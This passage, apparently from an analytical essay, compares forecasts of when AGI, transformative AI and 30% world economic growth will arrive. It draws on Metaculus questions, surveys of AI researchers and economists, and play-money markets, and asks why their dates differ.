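| General AI | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | About 1,900 | First half of 2026 |
| Transformative AI | May 2042 | April 2031 to January 2069 | 163 | October 2025 |
| Transformative AI | May 2040 | | 169 | February 2026 |
| World output 30% above its peak | January 2055 | December 2035 to 2123 | 114 | October 2025 |
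| World output 30% above its peak | October 2059 | August 2038 to 2134 | 114 | February 2026 |
| World energy use 30% above its peak | August 2073 | April 2038 to 2175 | 40 | October 2025 |

The general AI row uses an older forecast than the April 2030 median because it is closer in time to the others.

Milder growth questions also have late medians. In Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020), 36 forecasters gave a median of December 2052. But a ten-year average lags behind annual growth. If growth jumped from 3% to 9% and stayed there, the average would take five years to reach 6%. In WilliamKiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020), 92 forecasters in autumn 2025 gave a 43% chance of such a doubling before 2050, so their median date must be later than that. Doubling in four years requires average growth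 of about 19% a year.

All the growth and energy medians therefore fall after the researchers' median of 2047, while the transformative AI median falls before it. The early parts of these forecasts are much closer together. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of 30% growth by the end of 2035, about three years after the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 25% chance.

### What researchers expect after HLMI

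HLMI is defined by what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them, so it could arrive in 2047 while nearly every company carried on as before. World output can't rise by 30% until many companies have bought the machines, put them to work and sold what they make. The 2055 date for growth therefore marks a later stage of the same process than the 2047 date for HLMI.

A fairer comparison would use the researchers' own date for the effects of AI. Grace and colleagues didn't ask for one in the 2023 survey, but they did ask how likely it was that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years and 30 years after HLMI. The median answers were 20% and 80%. On a straight line between those points, the chance reaches 50% after 16 years. Adding this to 2047 gives about 2063.

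This date is rough, because the median of a sum isn't usually the sum of the medians. But dramatically faster technological progress is close to what Longterm Wiki calls transformative AI, which Metaculus users expect around 2040 to 2042, about 20 years before the researchers' date. Metaculus users' dates for 30% growth, 2055 and 2059, are also slightly earlier than 2063, although 30% growth is probably the harder milestone. So when both groups forecast the effects of AI, Metaculus gives earlier dates than the researchers, as in the usual order.

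### The same researchers, 69 years later

Researchers gave a far later date when asked about occupations instead of tasks. Of these researchers, 774 forecast when labour would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They gave this a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

The forecasts for HLMI and for occupations were more than 60 years apart in all three surveys by Grace and colleagues, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Yet the two milestones seem nearly identical, since it is hard to see which occupation would be left if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The two groups of respondents should also have had much the same views, because the surveys assigned most questions at random within one pool of researchers.

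The team doesn't know why. The order of the questions may be one reason. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. Also, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

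If the researchers' date is 2116, their median for full automation, then even Metaculus' energy question has an earlier median. But full automation, like HLMI, concerns what machines could do, so it's a different milestone from fast growth. All jobs might be automatable in 2060, but growth could stay modest if laws, costs or customers' preferences kept people in most of them. Fast growth could also come decades before full automation, if machines ran the factories, laboratories and offices but still couldn't replace a good primary school teacher.

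### Does 2055 fit Metaculus' other forecasts?

Metaculus forecasts of how quickly growth would follow AGI provide a check on the 2055 date. In *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*, forecasters estimate the time between AGI and the first year in which world output is 25% higher than in every previous year. The median was 3.36 years in October 2025 and 3.35 in July 2026. Adding 3.36 years to a general AI median of February 2033 gives mid-2036, almost two decades before 2055.

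In the background to that question, the Metaculus user nostramus quotes Cotra's definition of transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20% to 30% a year, if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The definition doesn't require such wide use to happen, and forecasters who agree on when the software will exist could still disagree about how long companies will take to adopt it.

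Part of the conflict between 2036 and 2055 comes from adding medians. Forecasters gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by February 2033, and a 50% chance that the gap would be at most 3.36 years. If the two are independent, there is only a 25% chance that both happen. Other combinations also lead to fast growth by 2036, such as very early AGI followed by a longer gap, but long delays are more likely than very early dates because both forecasts have long tails.

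A better estimate uses the quartiles. The middle half of the forecast for the gap ran from 1.59 years before AGI to 13.7 years after it. The estimates in the table come from splitting each forecast into four equally likely parts, picking a typical value for each part and adding the values.

| AGI arrives | Growth comes 5 years before | 1 year after | 8 years after | 35 years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
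| 2027 | 2022 | 2028 | 2035 | 2062 |
| 2031 | 2026 | 2032 | 2039 | 2066 |
| 2037 | 2032 | 2038 | 2045 | 2072 |
| 2060 | 2055 | 2061 | 2068 | 2095 |

The median of the 16 values is about 2042, midway between the two middle values, 2039 and 2045. The values in the outer rows and columns are guesses, but other reasonable choices would hardly change the median. A couple of the sums are already impossible, which makes 2042 slightly too early. Doing the sum properly therefore gives a date at least six years later than 2036, but still 13 years before 2055.

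Another question gives a result much closer to 2055. In Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), 174 forecasters gave a 58% chance that the world economy would grow by at least 30% in one of the 15 years after human-level AI. In the first half of 2026, Metaculus users gave general AI a 75% chance of arriving by June 2041. Multiplying the two (0.75 × 0.58 = 0.435) gives about a 44% chance that AGI arrives by then and 30% growth follows by June 2056. Fast growth could also come before 2056 if AGI arrived after June 2041, which would add a few points. The total is close to the 50% chance by January 2055 that forecasters gave directly.

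This calculation has its own problems:

- It assumes that the 58% applies whenever AGI arrives, even though the world might adopt AI faster in 2040 than in 2028.
- It treats "human-level AI" and the general AI question as the same milestone.
- The 58% and the 2055 date are from October 2025, but the 75% is from the following year. By February 2026 the growth median had moved to October 2059.

The individual forecasts behind the 58% also differ widely. In January 2025, when the figure was 60%, the middle half of them ran from 32% to 79%, according to Metaculus. Using those two numbers in the calculation instead of 58% gives a range of 24% to 59% by 2056. The close match with 2055 may therefore be partly luck.

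The two calculations give different results mainly because the two groups of forecasters disagree. Those on the gap question gave a 75% chance that 25% growth would come within 13.7 years of AGI, while those on the other question gave a 58% chance of 30% growth within 15 years. Raising the threshold from 25% to 30% seems unlikely to make that much difference, since an economy growing at ten times its normal rate could presumably grow a little faster. The gap question had only 65 forecasters at the time, against 174 for the other, and those 65 may have expected AI to have larger effects.

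Two further forecasts imply much slower growth. In October 2024, 25 people answered Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual GDP growth*, and their median was 9.3%. That is fast by historical standards but hard to reconcile with 25% growth three years after AGI. In August 2026, 52 people forecast the world's highest growth in any one year this century, in Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be*. Their median was 11.3%, and their upper quartile was 28.9%. They therefore gave 30% growth less than a 25% chance by 2100, which is inconsistent with the 50% chance by 2059 that forecasters gave it on the other question.

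### Small crowds and old forecasts

A median from a few dozen forecasters can move a long way for no obvious reason. In December 2024, 39 people had answered the energy question, and their median was August 2082. By October 2025, one more person had answered, and the median was nine years earlier. One of the earlier forecasters may also have revised their answer, but nothing happened to the world's energy supply in those ten months that would justify the change.

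The median for transformative AI has been almost as unsteady. It moved from June 2037 in July 2025, with 155 forecasters, to February 2044 by November, with 164. Some of that shift probably reflects a wider change of opinion, because the general AI median also moved later during 2025. But a swing of nearly seven years in four months means a comparison with the researchers' 2047 could look quite different depending on the month.

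Different crowds also give different dates for the same milestone. Manifold traders gave the 30% test a 45% chance of being met before 2043 in the market *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, and a 25% chance before 2035 in another version. A straight line through those points reaches 50% around 2045, which is at least ten years earlier than the Metaculus medians and slightly earlier than the researchers' HLMI date. Both markets are small and use play money, so 2045 isn't a reliable forecast, but the gap suggests that the choice of forecasters can shift the date by a decade or more.

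Old forecasts could also make a median later. The growth question opened in August 2020, when Metaculus users expected general AI around 2070. Anyone who answered then and never updated their forecast probably no longer believes it. Giving recent forecasts extra weight limits the problem, but a question with few visitors may have few recent forecasts.

However, the growth median has moved later, from March 2051 in October 2024, according to Metaculus, to October 2059 in February 2026. If neglect were the main reason it is late, new forecasts should have pulled it earlier. The number of forecasters stayed at 114 between October 2025 and February 2026 while the median moved by almost five years, so existing forecasters must have changed or withdrawn their answers. Over the same months, the medians for general AI and transformative AI moved earlier. At least some people who were paying attention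 had become more doubtful about explosive growth while others were becoming more confident about AI.

These forecasts may be out of date. The general AI median moved almost three years earlier between February and November 2026. A similar change would put the growth median around 2057, still well after 2047.

### Would AGI change the economy quickly?

A late date for fast growth makes sense if forecasters think the economy will take decades to absorb AGI. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which collects forecasts about American jobs, partly tests whether they do. The median forecast is that employment will be 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. Official projections that don't account for AI show employment growing by about 3% over a decade, so forecasters seem to expect AI to make employment about 7% lower in 2035 than it would otherwise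 be.

The median forecast of a 4% fall in employment can be consistent with the site's users expecting general AI in 2030, because the employment median covers futures with and without AGI. Interpolating between the median and upper quartile of the arrival forecast from the first half of 2026 gives about a 57% chance that general AI arrives by mid-2035. For the employment median to be a 4% fall, there must be a 50% chance of a smaller fall or of growth. Futures without AGI could account for up to 43 percentage points of that, so only 7 would have to come from futures with AGI. In principle, then, forecasters could expect large job losses in seven out of eight of the futures in which AGI arrives by 2035.

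The newer median of April 2030 implies a higher chance of AGI by 2035, so job losses must be small in more of the futures where AGI arrives by then. Even so, the employment forecast by itself rules out little. In some of those futures, AGI would have had only a year or two to affect jobs. Employment is also a poor guide to growth, because companies could produce far more with the same number of workers. The Hub's forecasters do expect productivity to grow while the working week gets about two hours shorter.

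The forecasters' written reasons give more detail about how quickly they expect AI to have effects. One forecaster expects new companies built around AI to take several years to displace existing ones. Jobs in photographic processing took from 2010 to 2015 to fall by half, even though digital photography had already made the work nearly obsolete. The same forecaster expects many jobs to include a long tail of tasks that AI is slow to master. Another thinks regulation may stop AI from doing all that it could. But the forecasters don't all expect the effects to be slow, as one expects mass unemployment by 2035.

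*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) is a better test because its survey specifies how capable AI becomes. Between October 2025 and February 2026, economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast the American economy under several scenarios. In the fastest, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Robots can assist in any home or factory, and AI can do the work of any freelance programmer, paralegal or customer service agent. AI is also as cheap and reliable as people are now.

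| Group | Annual US growth in 2045–49, all things considered | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |

Respondents also gave a growth rate that they thought had only a 10% chance of being exceeded. AI experts' median answer for the rapid scenario was 9.3%. These forecasts are for the United States, not the world, but a typical respondent would expect 30% growth to come long after an AI that sounds much like AGI, if at all.

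Economists most often explained their low figures by noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. A sceptic could answer that AI, unlike these earlier technologies, might do much of the work needed to adopt it. The rapid scenario includes AI that can finish years of research in months or days. Still, the survey shows that people can consistently expect both very capable AI soon and ordinary growth for decades afterwards.

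Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected highly capable AI to have different economic effects, and less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds. A late date on a growth question may therefore be weak evidence of when the forecaster expects AGI.

### How much do definitions explain?

If different definitions explain the gap, changing a question's wording alone should move a group's date, and asking all the groups the same question should bring their dates together.

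The evidence for the first explanation is very strong. Researchers were randomly assigned to answer about either tasks or occupations, and the two groups' dates were 69 years apart. That is four times the gap between Metaculus' general AI median and the researchers' HLMI date. Participants in FRI's 2022 tournament also gave far later dates when AGI was defined as replacing human labour rather than passing four tests.

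But the researchers' two milestones are so similar that a difference in difficulty can hardly explain a 69-year gap. Much of the gap probably comes from how the survey led people to think about the question. Agreeing on a definition of AGI wouldn't remove that kind of difference, since two surveys could use the same definition and still lead respondents to think about it differently.

The evidence fits the second prediction less well. AI Digest's respondents answered almost the same HLMI question as the researchers, but their date was about ten years earlier, even after adjusting for the question's format. The AI Futures Project and FRI's expert panel forecast similar milestones, but their dates were more than 20 years apart. The researchers' answers about what follows HLMI can be used to estimate their date for transformative AI. Metaculus users give an earlier date than that estimate, by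 about as much as they do for AGI.

Differences in definition can explain why a growth question on Metaculus has a later median than the researcher survey, but not why platforms usually give earlier dates than researchers. If anything, matching the milestones more carefully makes the usual order clearer, because researchers also give later dates for the harder milestones.

The median forecast is February 2033 for general AI and January 2055 for fast growth in world output, but these medians can't show how much of the 22-year gap comes from the difference between the milestones. The first is based on about 1,900 forecasters and the second on 114, and nobody has reported how many people answered both questions. The gap could reflect a belief that fast growth will take that long to follow AGI, or it could arise because people who answer questions about world output are more sceptical about AI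 than people who come to the site to forecast AGI.

Metaculus could test this by calculating both medians for only the people who answered both questions. If their medians for AGI and 30% growth are also about 20 years apart, the harder milestone explains the late date. If the gap is three or four years, as forecasters on the gap question predict, most of the difference comes from who chose to answer.
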